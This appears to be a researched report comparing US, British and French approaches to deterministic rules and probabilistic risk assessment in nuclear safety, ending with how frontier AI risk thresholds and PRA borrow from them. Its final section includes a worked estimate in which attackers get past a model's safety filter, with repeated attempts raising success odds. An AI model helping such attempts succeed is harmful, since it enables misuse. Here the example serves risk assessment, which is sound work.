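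For a very small reactor, a simpler analysis may be more reliable. If the developer can show that even the worst physically possible release would give someone at the site boundary a dose of less than 1 rem, the frequency of the accident hardly matters. The NRC accepts such bounding calculations where the developer can justify them, but not as the entire analysis, because it argues that pessimistic assumptions can hide which parts of the plant contribute most to the risk.

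The Union of Concerned Scientists also objected to letting developers rely solely on "inherent" characteristics, such as a core that loses power as it heats up, unless tests showed them to be at least as reliable as engineered safety features. The NRC agreed that there should be limits, but pointed to a more general clause that lets developers demonstrate performance by analysis, tests, prototypes, operating experience or a combination of these. A developer might therefore support an important safety claim mainly by analysis. The updates every five years should improve the estimates as experience accumulates, but by then it may be very expensive to add a barrier that seemed unnecessary under the first estimate.

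## The ADVANCE Act, Executive Order 14300 and the 2026 rewriting of reactor rules

Part 53 left the older rules in Parts 50 and 52 in place, and every operating U.S. power reactor has a license under one of them. In July 2026 the NRC proposed letting applicants and operators under those rules replace many fixed requirements with risk-informed alternatives as well. It was acting on a 2024 law that changed its mission and a 2025 presidential order to rewrite its regulations.

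### A new mission and a set of deadlines

The ADVANCE Act of 2024 required the NRC to revise its mission statement to say that its licensing must be efficient and not unnecessarily limit the use of nuclear energy or its benefits to society. Congress left the standard of adequate protection unchanged. In a July 2026 news release, the NRC (2026) says its purpose includes "enabling the deployment of nuclear power for the benefit of society".

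President Trump signed Executive Order 14300 in May 2025. In it, he accuses the NRC of guarding against remote risks without enough regard for the drawbacks of such caution, and orders a "wholesale revision" of the agency's regulations. The NRC must focus safety assessments on "credible, realistic risks", using thresholds based on data where feasible. It must decide within 18 months on an application to build and operate a new reactor, and within a year on one to keep an existing reactor running. It must also set stricter conditions for demanding design changes once construction has begun.

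The order gave the agency nine months to propose the new rules and 18 months to finish them, according to Mondaq's *Ordering The Reform Of The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (Trump EO Tracker)*. The first deadline passed in February 2026 and the second falls in late November. By September the NRC had proposed nearly all of the rules, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *NIA Statement on Eight Nuclear Regulatory Commission Proposed Rules*. The agency's chairman, Ho Nieh, expected the July package to reach the Commission for a final decision around the end of 2026 or early in 2027, Power Magazine reported in *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*. The package was still a proposal in mid-November, so nobody yet knows how the NRC will change it in response to comments.

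The NRC has already changed its procedures to fit the deadlines. K&L Gates reports that a final rule of November 2026 puts most contested licensing cases on 18-month or 12-month schedules. The agency dropped two of its more restrictive ideas. One would have limited representation by people who are not lawyers, and the other would have required opponents to argue the merits of an objection before the NRC agreed to hear it.

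### Alternatives to fixed requirements

An applicant that does not want to meet a rule must currently ask for an exemption and show, among other things, that special circumstances justify it. Under two proposed sections, 10 CFR 50.220 and 52.220, it could instead submit its own risk-informed or performance-based criterion for approval. In the July proposal, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission says it has in mind alternatives to rules that set numerical limits on quantities such as temperature, pressure and dose. The commission would keep a record of the alternatives it approves so that later applicants could use them.

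The agency decided against revising each prescriptive rule because that would take too much work and could disturb the licensing basis of operating plants. The existing limits would stay in the regulations, but as defaults that a company could try to replace. There is a reasonable case for this, since an open procedure for alternatives may be better than a rule with hundreds of exceptions, like the old fire rules. However, a company that asks for an exemption has to explain why its case is special. Under 50.220 it would only have to show that its own criterion is good enough, perhaps largely with a PRA. After one favorable decision, other plants could use the same criterion without a change in the rule.

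The NRC would treat the General Design Criteria similarly. An applicant could depart from a criterion by identifying and justifying the departure in its license application, without a separate exemption. The agency says it would review the justification as it does now, in which case the change would mainly save the applicant paperwork.

The change to Criterion 28, which covers accidents that suddenly raise a reactor's power, is more substantial. Designers must currently analyze two accidents involving control rods. In a pressurized-water reactor, the housing of a rod's drive may break, and the pressure then shoots the rod out of the core. In a boiling-water reactor, where the rods enter from below, a rod may come loose from its drive and drop out. Under the change, the applicant could propose a different accident to analyze.

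This makes sense for a reactor whose rods cannot leave the core in either of these ways. The argument is weaker for an ordinary pressurized-water reactor. A generic estimate that assumed sound nozzles would have greatly understated the chance of such an ejection at Davis-Besse, where the nozzles were cracked.

### Sorting events by frequency

The proposal would add definitions of "design basis event" and "beyond design basis event" to Part 50. Draft guidance, DG-1454, would supply the frequency thresholds that separate them. Designers would still have to rely on safety-related equipment and use conservative analysis for the more frequent events, but they could use more realistic assumptions and rely on other equipment as well for the rarer ones. Companies that apply at least 180 days after the rule takes effect would have to use the definitions, and existing operators could adopt them voluntarily.

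The second category resembles the one that the NRC's task force proposed after Fukushima, but the NRC now mainly wants to remove unnecessary conservatism from the analysis of rare events. It would keep its rules on failed shutdowns and station blackout, which it says work without full design-basis treatment. But it acknowledges that some events no rule specifically addresses could drop out of consideration because they are not credible. Failed shutdowns and blackouts also had no specific rules until the NRC wrote them in the 1980s.

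DG-1454 sorts events by the frequency of the initiating event, such as a pipe break or a loss of grid power. TerraPower's method instead uses the frequency of the whole accident sequence, including the failure of backup systems. The NRC chose initiating events because calculating sequence frequencies usually takes a full PRA or a similar study, which Part 50 does not require. Using initiating events also prevents a designer from moving an event out of the design basis by claiming that the backup systems almost never fail.

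A designer might still do so by dividing the event into smaller ones. Suppose the threshold were 1 in 100,000 per year, and a pipe could break at any of ten similar welds, each with a frequency of 5 in a million per year. The breaks have a combined frequency of 5 in 100,000 per year and belong in the design basis, but each would fall below the threshold if counted separately. The rules for grouping events therefore matter as much as the thresholds.

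The order's call for thresholds "backed" by data is also easier to meet for some events than for others. The NRC already uses frequencies to choose the tornado winds, hurricanes and earthquakes that a plant must withstand, and there are long records of storms. No such record exists for large pipe breaks, so the agency had to rely on expert opinion.

### Changes without the NRC's approval

Under 10 CFR 50.59, an operator may change its plant without NRC approval unless the change meets one of eight conditions. Two of these cover changes that would more than minimally increase the frequency of an accident or the likelihood that important equipment will malfunction. When the NRC last rewrote the rule, in 1999, it did not let operators use PRA results to decide whether a change meets these two conditions.

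Proposed paragraph 50.59(e) would let operators screen changes by using probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) to calculate the effect on core damage frequency and large early release frequency. The PRA would have to cover the change fully, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) must have accepted it in an earlier application. The change would also have to maintain defense in depth and safety margins. The NRC says that PRA would supplement the deterministic licensing basis without replacing it, and that operators would screen changes more consistently.

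This would change what the operator measures. In a hypothetical example, accidents involving a certain valve contribute 0.2 in a million to a plant's CDF, and a cheaper maintenance schedule would triple the valve's failure rate. That is more than a minimal increase in the likelihood of a malfunction, but the CDF would rise by only 0.4 in a million, within the lowest of the three regions in Regulatory Guide 1.174. Twenty such changes would add 8 in a million.

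It would also change who judges defense in depth. When an operator submits a request under Regulatory Guide 1.174, an NRC reviewer decides whether the proposed change preserves defense in depth. Under 50.59(e), the operator would decide, and the NRC could only check that decision afterward.

A second proposed amendment would let operators change their calculation methods under an NRC-approved program for testing models. At present, an operator generally needs approval to replace a method described in its safety analysis, unless the new results are "conservative or essentially the same" or the NRC has already approved the new method for that use. Under the program, the operator would check that the software solves its equations correctly, compare the results with experiments and quantify the uncertainty. The NRC would review this process for each type of calculation, but not necessarily each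 new model.

Suppose a containment is designed for 60 pounds per square inch. The old method predicts a peak of 56 in an accident, and a newer one predicts 50. The building hasn't changed, but the apparent margin has grown from 4 to 10, and the operator may want to use some of it. If the new method is more accurate, the old one understated the containment's margin, but if the new method leaves out something important, the operator would be using margin the plant needs. In 1999 the Commission kept control over methods to oversee such margins.

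### What would stay mandatory

The proposal would keep a good deal of the deterministic system, though often in a form that a company could ask to vary.

| Subject | What would change | What would still be required |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical limits in Parts 50 and 52 | Companies could propose their own criteria | The NRC's approval and reasonable assurance of adequate protection |
| General Design Criteria | No separate exemption for a departure | A justification of each departure |
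| Sudden increases in power | No prescribed analysis of rod ejection or rod drop | A justified design-basis accident for the control of reactivity |
| Events beyond the design basis | More realistic analysis and a wider choice of equipment | The existing rules on failed shutdowns, station blackout and hydrogen |
| Large release from the core | Wording that also fits reactors without a conventional containment | Dose calculations with conservative assumptions that count only safety-related safeguards |
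| Changes to a plant | PRA results could satisfy two of the eight conditions in 50.59, and a new program could relax a third | The other five conditions, and approval of the program for testing models |

The requirement to analyze a large release does the most to preserve the older approach. The designer must assume that much of the core's radioactive material has escaped from the fuel, however improbable that is, and show that the plant limits the dose to the public. The proposal also keeps the requirement in 10 CFR 50.46 to analyze loss-of-coolant accidents. But 50.220 would allow alternatives to criteria such as the dose and temperature limits in these rules. In a particular case, the only minimum a company could not negotiate might therefore be adequate protection itself, which the NRC has never defined as a number.

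The NRC would add or tighten a few requirements. Operators of plants built to a certified design can sometimes alter or permanently remove equipment meant for severe accidents without approval. The July proposal would make them consider all severe accidents before doing so, partly because another of its provisions would otherwise widen this gap.

Part 57, a separate proposal for very small reactors, also includes a new fixed limit. An applicant would have to show that an accident would give a person at the site boundary no more than 1 rem, and the reactor could contain no more than ten metric tons of uranium, thorium and plutonium (National Law Review, *NRC Proposes New Licensing Framework for Microreactors*, 2026). The NRC calls the mass limit an additional measure of defense in depth. It would restrict the possible release and the decay heat even if the dose calculation were wrong. However,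 the agency has asked whether to replace it with a performance-based limit.

*Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026) describes a second set of reactor changes, which followed the July package in September. These changes would take a more risk-informed approach to earthquake design and revise how the NRC imposes new requirements on existing plants.

### Radiation doses and test data

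American rules limit most nuclear workers to 5 rem a year and require operators to keep doses as low as reasonably achievable (ALARA), even when they are already below the limits. Mondaq's *NRC Proposes Overhaul Of Radiation Protection Framework* (2026) reports that the NRC proposed in July to replace ALARA with a "graded approach to dose management". The agency considers the present standards too subjective and says they lead to excessive conservatism.

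Executive Order 14300 told the NRC to consider fixed dose limits instead of relying on the linear model, which assumes that every additional dose adds a proportional risk of cancer. The agency concluded that science does not currently support a threshold below which radiation is categorically safe. It kept the linear model, so it did not adopt every change the order suggested.

But if the linear model is right, reducing a dose that is already below the limit still prevents harm. Suppose shielding would cut the annual dose to each of 100 workers from 1 rem to half a rem. That avoids 50 person-rem a year, worth $50,000 under the NRC's 1983 guideline of $1,000 per person-rem. An operator required only to stay within the limit would not have to buy the shielding, even if it cost much less. Whether workers would lose this protection depends on what the graded approach requires at low doses.

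In October 2026 the NRC finished a rule that lets companies support a commercial license application with analyses and test data from reactors built under Energy Department or military programs. According to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD data*, supporters such as the Heritage Foundation and the reactor developer Valar Atomics called the traditional route slow and expensive. Opponents included the Union of Concerned Scientists and two state energy agencies. Some commenters feared that classified data would keep the public from examining the evidence, and that the two departments accept different levels of risk.

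Common Dreams' *Are Trump's nuclear plans illegal?* reports that thirteen groups had earlier argued the draft was unlawful because it would let companies bypass the NRC's safety review. The final text does not support so broad a charge, since applicants must still meet every NRC requirement and identify any differences in design, site or hazards that could affect safety, according to ExecutiveGov's *NRC Finalizes Rule on DOE, DOW Reactor Demonstration Data*.

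A demonstration reactor provides data on how pumps, fuel and controls behave, but very little on rare accidents. If a design had a serious accident on average once in 10,000 years of operation, the chance of one happening during a two-year demonstration would be about 1 in 5,000.

### Pressure on the people who apply the rules

The proposed rules would require the NRC's staff to judge more often whether a company's own criterion or risk estimate is good enough, at a time when the agency is losing experienced people and some of its independence.

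In June 2025 President Trump dismissed Commissioner Christopher Hanson, a former chairman of the agency, without giving a cause. Congress had given commissioners fixed five-year terms and allowed a president to remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Hanson said his dismissal was contrary to law and precedent. Since February 2025, another order has required independent agencies to send significant rules to the White House for review. Elected officials may legitimately want a say in regulations that cost billions of dollars, but a commissioner who can lose the job over a vote has a reason to avoid unwelcome findings. An outside reader cannot tell from a rule's text whether this happened.

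The agency is losing staff faster than usual, and the White House budget for 2027 would cut nearly 200 more full-time positions, FedScoop reports. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May 2026 that the NRC had lost "the very senior, most experienced folks" and would replace them with interns and fellows. This loss matters more for a risk-informed rule than for a prescriptive one, because finding weak assumptions in a PRA takes experience.

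In *Trump has undermined the agency tasked with making sure America never has another nuclear meltdown*, Nilsen (2026) describes an internal proposal to cut annual inspection hours by 40 percent while keeping the inspectors stationed at each plant. If operators approve more of their own changes under 50.59, the NRC will depend more on later inspections to find mistakes, so the two proposals would weaken oversight more together than either would alone.

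The NRC is also narrowing the role of the ACRS. The order required the agency to reduce the committee to the legal minimum. The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026) reports that a rule published in November would focus the committee's reviews on "novel or noteworthy" safety issues and end its regular reviews of license renewals and safety research. The ACRS could also no longer recommend a new rule on its own initiative and receive an answer within 90 days. The rule takes effect in February 2027 unless the NRC receives significant adverse comments.

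The committee's chairman, Greg Halnon, supports the change, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026). The change would let the nine-member committee spend its time on unfamiliar designs. But the ACRS has also been useful on familiar ones, as in 2006, when it persuaded the NRC to strengthen the pipe-break rule for ordinary reactors. Under the change, the ACRS would still advise on proposed safety standards and do other reviews at the Commission's request, but it would have less power to raise a problem that the Commission had not asked about.

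### Have safety standards changed?

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and its supporters say that the new rules remove waste without changing safety standards. They have good evidence of waste from the construction of two reactors at the Vogtle plant. The NRC says the project needed nearly 200 license amendments. Some concerned text with little or no effect on safety, including the bibliography of a document whose entire text the license had fixed. Nieh also argues that exemptions are inefficient and unpredictable, and that companies need a choice of licensing routes because reactors now differ so much. He says the July package "strips out rigid frameworks and unnecessary conservatism".

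Critics fear a return to the arrangement Congress ended in the 1970s, in which the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power. Paul Gunter of Beyond Nuclear, an antinuclear group, makes this comparison in the Common Dreams release. Allison Macfarlane, who chaired the NRC after Fukushima, told Nilsen that political influence over a regulator puts the whole country at risk. She cited the collusion between the Japanese government and the plant's owner before the accident.

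The July proposal gives this concern some basis, because the NRC says it considered the economic and security benefits of more nuclear power when it developed the changes. It is allowed to consider those benefits for rules that go beyond adequate protection, but not when deciding what adequate protection requires. Much therefore depends on which existing requirements the agency decides go beyond adequate protection.

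The legal standards are therefore unchanged, as claimed, but this doesn't guarantee that plants will stay as safe. A company that replaces a conservative limit with a more realistic one may use up part of a plant's margin above adequate protection while still meeting the legal standard. In some cases that margin will have been useless, as with the Vogtle bibliography or diesel tests that wear out the engines, but in others it protects against errors that nobody has found.

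The NRC estimates in its draft analysis that the package would save the agency and the industry $1.86 billion, or about $800 million if future savings are discounted at 7 percent a year. The summary gives no estimate of how much accident risk would change. This would be hard to estimate before companies have proposed their alternatives, but without an estimate the NRC cannot show by calculation that the conservatism it wants to remove is unnecessary.

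## How Britain and France combine the two approaches

The NRC writes detailed rules and decides when a company may depart from them. British law instead gives operators a general duty to reduce risk, and each operator has to argue that it has fulfilled that duty at its plant. French operators must demonstrate safety mainly by deterministic analysis and use PRA to check and supplement that analysis.

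### The British safety case

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) requires every licensed operator to write a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that the plant is safe enough at each stage of its life. Researchers have since proposed the same format for AI. Inspectors judge safety cases against ONR's published principles, currently the *Safety Assessment Principles for Nuclear Facilities* (2020). ONR consulted on a replacement in the summer of 2026 and expected to publish the final version in December, according to nuclear-news' *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles for* (2026).

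The consultation draft, ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), asks for three kinds of analysis at a power reactor:

- Design-basis analysis covers plant faults expected more often than about once in 100,000 years. The analyst assumes the worst single failure and the least favorable maintenance state that the operator's rules allow, and uses cautious assumptions to show that the safety equipment copes.
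- PRA, which the British call probabilistic safety analysis, should use realistic data as far as possible. If one type of accident contributes about a tenth of the risk or more, the operator should be able to justify it.
- Severe-accident analysis allows for the possibility that the other two analyses are wrong or incomplete. The analyst studies how an accident could threaten the remaining barriers and what could still limit the release, and should not dismiss an accident only because it is rare.

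Suppose a pipe is expected to break twice in a million years. The operator can leave this fault out of the design-basis analysis but must still show by other means that it has reduced the risk far enough. If the break could melt the core, the operator also needs a plan for a melted core, whatever the cause. ONR also tells operators not to avoid the design-basis requirements by dividing similar faults into smaller ones.

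### Two levels for each risk

Each of ONR's numerical targets has two levels. Risks above the basic safety level are unacceptable, and risks below the basic safety objective are "broadly acceptable". For an individual's risk of death from accidents at the plant, the levels are 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million a year. The American health objectives are close to the lower level.

ONR also sets a target for societal risk, which the American objectives lack. Accidents that kill 100 or more people, immediately or eventually, should happen at a site less than once in 100,000 years, and the objective is once in 10 million years. Suppose an accident gave a million people an average dose of 2 millisieverts (0.2 rem) each. On the usual assumption that each sievert carries about a 5 percent chance of fatal cancer, about 100 of them would eventually die. If such an accident happened once in 100,000 years,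 each person's added risk of death would be only 1 in a billion a year, but the site would be at the limit for societal risk.

Neither level is a legal limit. An old plant whose risk is above the basic safety level may keep running if its operator can show that nothing more is reasonably practicable in the short term and has a plan to reduce the risk. Even when a plant's risk is below the objective, its operator can break the law by refusing a cheap and useful improvement.

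In the 2026 draft, ONR replaces the objective with a "regulatory focus level". The two figures for individual risk and the two for societal risk stay the same, but the lower level changes from a goal to the point below which inspectors stop asking for improvements, provided the risk estimate is credible. A low estimate would reduce scrutiny of the plant, so it becomes more important for inspectors to check the estimate.

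### As low as reasonably practicable

The legal duty comes from the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, which requires employers to protect people "so far as is reasonably practicable". Engineers usually say that risk must be as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). The operator must adopt a safety measure unless the money, time or trouble it takes is grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk, a test that goes back to a 1949 court case about coal mining. ONR's *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP* sums this up in two questions: what more could the operator do, and why shouldn't it?

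The law gives no figure for gross disproportion. At the public inquiry into the Sizewell B plant, John Locke, a former head of the Health and Safety Executive, suggested that operators should spend up to three times the value of the benefit to protect workers. For the public, he suggested about twice the benefit when the risk is low and around ten times when it is higher. In the simplified calculation for American filtered vents, a $15 million filter was worth buying only if it prevented $30 billion of damage in each core melt, but with a factor of ten, preventing $3 billion of damage would be enough to justify it.

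Operators seldom need such a calculation, because ONR normally accepts "relevant good practice", meaning controls that have reduced similar risks far enough elsewhere. An operator may choose another approach but must then show that it protects people equally well. ONR does not accept a cost-benefit analysis on its own, and it does not consider whether the operator can afford the measure.

ONR's 2026 draft also restricts an argument the NRC used to defend its Davis-Besse decision, which was to average seven weeks of higher risk over a whole year. ONR says operators should not justify a temporary increase in risk solely by its short duration, by numerical estimates or by averaging. It also warns inspectors about operators that repeatedly extend the period. Under these principles, FirstEnergy could still have asked to wait, but it would have needed better evidence about the condition of the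 nozzles.

### The 2025 taskforce and the government's response

The general duty has no fixed stopping point, and good practice becomes more demanding over time. In 2025 the government appointed a Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce, led by the economist John Fingleton, to find ways of building plants faster and more cheaply. In its interim report, the Taskforce (2025) found that British regulation was generally effective in securing safety, and reported praise for its adaptability. But many of those it consulted wanted a fresh look at ALARP, and the Taskforce said the way operators and regulators interpreted "reasonably practicable" fostered risk aversion.

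The final report, published that November, made 47 recommendations. Its summary, the Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025), says safety cases should again be documents for operators to use, "not a paper exercise for regulatory approval". The taskforce also wanted the government, rather than individual regulators, to decide how much risk is tolerable.

The UK government accepted all the recommendations in principle and set out its plans in *Building our nuclear nation* in March 2026. It promised an expert panel to clarify the terms for tolerable risk by June, a legal definition of "grossly disproportionate", and completion of all the reforms by the end of 2027. It also plans to let ONR consider economic growth, climate and national security. ONR's view had been that it had no authority to weigh benefits such as decarbonization or "keeping the lights on".

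The government's main example of excessive caution is ONR's target of 0.02 millisieverts a year for the public's dose from a nuclear site. It compares this with the 2.6 millisieverts a year that the average person in Britain receives from all sources, and says that the target leads to expensive upgrades with no health benefits. At 5 percent per sievert, 0.02 millisieverts carries a cancer risk of 1 in a million, which is the "broadly acceptable" boundary. The government is keeping the linear model of radiation risk, which implies that any reduction in dose has some benefit, so it would be more consistent to say that the benefits are too small to justify the cost. The ALARP test already allows operators to make that argument.

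The definition of gross disproportion could matter more. If Parliament chose a factor of two for every risk, the filter in the example would be required only if it prevented at least $15 billion of damage in each core melt, instead of $3 billion. A fixed factor would make decisions more predictable, but it would also give the uncertain estimate of accident frequency more influence over them.

Progress has been slow. *Government 'slow walking' on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* (Wangmo, 2026) reports that the Centre for British Progress, a think tank, found significant headway on only 10 of the 47 recommendations. By the end of September, some clarifications of how to define risk were more than 90 days late. ONR has issued a policy explaining that the law does not prescribe relevant good practice. It has also revised its guidance on safety cases to encourage clearer and more proportionate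 arguments, according to *UK nuclear regulators set out plans to implement reforms* (World Nuclear News, 2026).

### Practical elimination in France

French operators must use cautious deterministic analysis to show that a plant can withstand a defined set of incidents and accidents. A 2012 ministerial order also requires probabilistic analysis, unless the operator shows that it would serve no purpose. Probabilistic analysis is particularly useful for finding combinations of failures that the defined set left out.

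France also requires the designer to "practically eliminate" accidents that could cause a large release, or one too early for the authorities to protect people. *Practical elimination of accident situations for water cooled nuclear power reactors* (2020), by IRSN, the public institute that then advised the French regulator, describes two ways to do this. The designer first tries to make the accident physically impossible. For example, a used-fuel pool with no pipe connected below the top of the fuel cannot drain down to the fuel through a broken pipe. If the designer can't make the accident impossible, it must show with a high degree of confidence that the accident is extremely unlikely. IRSN says the regulator can assess this justification only case by case, using deterministic arguments supplemented by probabilities.

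The EPR, a large pressurized-water reactor, was designed with this requirement in mind. One accident its designers had to eliminate is a core melt at high pressure, in which the vessel could fail violently and spray molten fuel into the containment. The EPR has extra valves that let the crew lower the pressure before that happens. If the core melted once in a million years and the valves failed one time in 100, the dangerous accident would happen once in 100 million years. Under the technical guidelines that French and German experts wrote for the EPR, a designer cannot prove practical elimination just by getting below a general frequency limit. The designer also has to show, for instance, that the valves would work in the heat of a severe accident and do not depend on the equipment whose failure caused it.

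The plant must be able to contain a core melt at low pressure, but such a melt does not have to be practically eliminated. In the EPR, the molten core would spread over a large area at the bottom of the containment, where water would cool it. After Fukushima, EDF, which owns the French plants, said that the equipment for removing the core's heat could withstand earthquakes stronger than those in the design basis. ASN, the French nuclear safety authority at the time, said that before the EPR at Flamanville in Normandy could start, EDF still had to show that its essential emergency equipment was robust.

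### The welds at Flamanville

EDF used a related argument, called break exclusion, for the pipes that carry steam from Flamanville's steam generators. It committed to making them to such a high standard that it did not have to design the plant for a complete break. The argument depended on the quality of the pipes and their welds, but some of the welds did not meet that standard. Eight of these were in the passages through the containment's double wall, where they were hard to reach, and EDF wanted to start the reactor before repairing them.

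In June 2019 ASN told EDF to repair the eight welds first. ASN's president later told a committee of the lower house of the French parliament that this position had led to an extensive repair program and a considerable delay. ASN authorized the reactor's commissioning in May 2024, and the first chain reaction followed that September.

A calculation that the pipes would probably hold was not enough, because EDF had used their exceptional quality as a reason not to provide other protection. ASN was right to insist on more, even though it was expensive. If the welds were worse than promised, the plant might face an accident it was not designed to withstand.

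The EPR guidelines are stricter about the main cooling pipes. Designers may exclude a complete break of these pipes too, but the emergency cooling and the containment must still be able to handle the amount of water that such a break would release. This resembles the condition that made the NRC's abandoned pipe-break rule unattractive to American operators. Such a requirement was easier to apply to the EPR because its designers could provide the capacity from the start and did not have to justify changes to an existing plant.

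### What the international standard requires

The International Atomic Energy Agency's design standard for nuclear power plants, SSR-2/1, requires designers to use both methods. They must show by deterministic analysis that the plant meets its safety limits in the accidents it is designed for. They then use PRA to check that no feature or type of accident contributes disproportionately to the risk, and to compare the result with any numerical targets the country has set. The standard also requires the single-failure criterion and the practical elimination of large or early releases.

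The IAEA's general standard on safety assessment, *Safety Assessment for Facilities and Activities*, makes the operator responsible for the assessment and requires independent verification before it goes to the regulator. The standard does not specify how low the calculated risk must be, so countries can follow it and still set different targets. For the version of the EPR reactor proposed for Britain, EDF Energy's *Safety requirements and PSA objectives* lists both the British targets and the French probabilistic objectives.

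### Who must prove what when the calculated risk is low

Suppose a plant has one backup pump where the regulator now expects two. According to the operator's PRA, a second pump would lower the core damage frequency by only 1 in a million per year.

| Country | Who has to make the case | What they have to show |
|---|---|---|
| United States, if the plant's licensing basis requires the second pump | The operator | That it qualifies for an exemption or license change, usually by meeting all five principles of Regulatory Guide 1.174 |
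| United States, if the expectation is new | The NRC | That the pump is needed for adequate protection or compliance, or that it would bring a substantial safety gain worth its cost |
| Britain | The operator | That its other measures protect people equally well, or that the cost of the pump is grossly disproportionate |
| France | The operator | That its deterministic demonstration holds with one pump and, if the pump helps prevent a large release, that such a release remains practically eliminated |

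The countries differ most when the expectation is new. In the United States, the low estimate would probably prevent the NRC from requiring the pump, because a reduction of 1 in a million is far too small to count as substantial. In Britain, the same estimate would help the operator but would not be enough by itself. If the case went to a criminal court, the operator would have to prove that doing more was not reasonably practicable. In France, EDF must compare its older plants with current standards in a safety review every ten years.

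The British and French arrangements protect better against an error in the PRA, because the operator must give reasons that do not depend on the estimate. They also leave the operator less certain about what the regulator will accept, which was one of the British taskforce's criticisms. In Britain, this difference from the United States may shrink. Under ONR's draft, inspectors would not ask for the second pump if the plant's risks were credibly below the regulatory focus level, although the operator would still have a legal duty to consider it.

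## Combining minimum rules and quantitative risk arguments for frontier AI

Regulators of frontier AI will also have to decide what a developer must prove when its own estimate shows that a safeguard adds little. Researchers working on this problem have borrowed defense in depth, numerical limits on acceptable risk, and PRA from nuclear safety.

### What AI researchers have taken from nuclear practice

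*Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023) starts from the NRC's definition of defense in depth and recommends that AI developers also build several layers of protection. It argues that layers suit any technology that is complex, faces uncertain threats and does great harm when it fails. It draws the details from cybersecurity, which it describes as a richer source than nuclear power.

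Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, asked what role numerical limits should play. They distinguish three kinds of threshold:

- A compute threshold concerns the amount of computation used to train a model. It is easy to measure but only loosely related to risk.
- A capability threshold concerns what the model can do, such as giving useful instructions for acquiring a biological weapon.
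- A risk threshold limits the likelihood and severity of harm. It might state how much a model may add to the yearly probability of a successful biological attack.

As of 2024, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published capability thresholds, but companies did not appear to have clear limits on how much risk they would accept. Koessler and colleagues advised them to set such limits, called risk thresholds, and then build a risk model that traces the path from a capability to the harm it could cause. Companies would use the model to find the level of capability at which the risk becomes too high. Risk thresholds would then inform their decisions, but they would rely mainly on capability tests because these are more reliable than risk estimates.

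The NRC uses its safety goals in a similar way, to judge whether plants in general need a new requirement. Koessler and colleagues cite this as an exception, since most industries compare risk estimates directly with a limit.

Unlike a limit on a reactor's core damage frequency, an AI threshold also needs a baseline. Suppose ten developers are about to release equally capable models, and the first release will add 1 in 1,000 to the yearly probability of a serious attack. Each of the other nine developers can argue that attackers will have an equivalent model anyway, so its own release adds almost nothing. If the first developer expects the others to release soon, it can argue the same. All ten models then pass a limit that the first should have failed. Koessler and colleagues warn that counting competitors' expected systems could encourage this kind of recklessness.

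### Two methods for estimating the risk

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) turns PRA into a procedure for assessing an AI system. Nuclear analysts begin with events that disturb the plant, whereas AI assessors begin with the system's capabilities, specialist knowledge and affordances (the tools, access and surroundings that let it act). They also go through the people, institutions and ecosystems the system could harm.

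For each item, they ask what new harm would become possible if that item reached its highest plausible level while everything else stayed the same. They consider harm from both competence and incompetence. A model may cause harm because it is good at finding software flaws or because it misunderstands an instruction. The two may also combine, as when a model skillfully carries out a plan whose side effects it has overlooked.

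The assessors then trace each danger forward from the system to the harm and backward from the harm, much as nuclear analysts use event trees and fault trees. They place the outcome in one of six severity bands and one of nine likelihood bands. The bands are deliberately coarse because nobody knows enough to justify a precise probability.

The figures in this example are invented. Assessors want to estimate the chance that somebody will use a model for a serious cyberattack within a year. They think there is a 50 percent chance that the model is capable enough and, if it is, a 20 percent chance that a competent attacker will try to use it. In tests, people trying to get past the model's safety filter succeeded 30 percent of the time. The assessors expect one such misuse in 100 to cause serious harm.

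Estimated risk = 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.01 = 3 in 10,000 per year

The 30 percent is the weakest number. If it is the success rate of a single attempt, an attacker who tries ten times has a 97 percent chance of getting through, and the estimate rises to about 1 in 1,000. Even this treats the attempts as independent. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) points out that attackers learn from failure, so assuming independence underestimates the risk.

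A nuclear PRA adds the frequencies of all its accident sequences. Wisakanto and colleagues instead report the highest risk level found in each group of scenarios, so that milder scenarios don't dilute a serious one. This can hide an accumulation of moderate risks. Twenty scenarios with a probability of 3 in 10,000 each would have a combined probability of about 6 in 1,000, but the report card would show the same risk level as for one. A separate table counts the scenarios in each band, which can help a careful reader notice the accumulation.

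Touzet and colleagues define risk modeling as building scenarios and estimating their likelihood and harm, and they criticize most AI research for doing only one of these. A capability test score is an input to a risk model and cannot replace its result. They describe a method for connecting test scores to risk estimates, in which Murray showed cybersecurity experts increasingly difficult tasks that an AI model could solve. The experts then estimated how likely attackers with such a model would be to complete one step of an attack.

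Touzet and colleagues recommend combining the steps with Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of linked events in which the probability of each event depends on the others. For example, a network can represent that an attacker who can get past a safety filter is probably also better at the rest of the attack. They outline one possible system in which developers build the risk models, independent experts audit them, and regulators compare the results with limits set in advance.

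They also surveyed how nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations manage risk, and found both deterministic and probabilistic methods in all five. An airliner must still be able to climb if an engine fails at the worst moment of takeoff, however unlikely that is. Banks calculate the probability of losses, but regulators also require them to show they could survive prescribed crises. The US Navy's SUBSAFE program, which certifies that submarines will stay watertight and can recover from flooding, does not accept PRA as evidence because nobody can verify its results.

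### What nuclear analysts have that AI analysts lack

| What nuclear PRA relies on | Situation for frontier AI in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Failure records for pumps, valves and diesel generators | Few recorded accidents, and tests with an uncertain relation to real harm |
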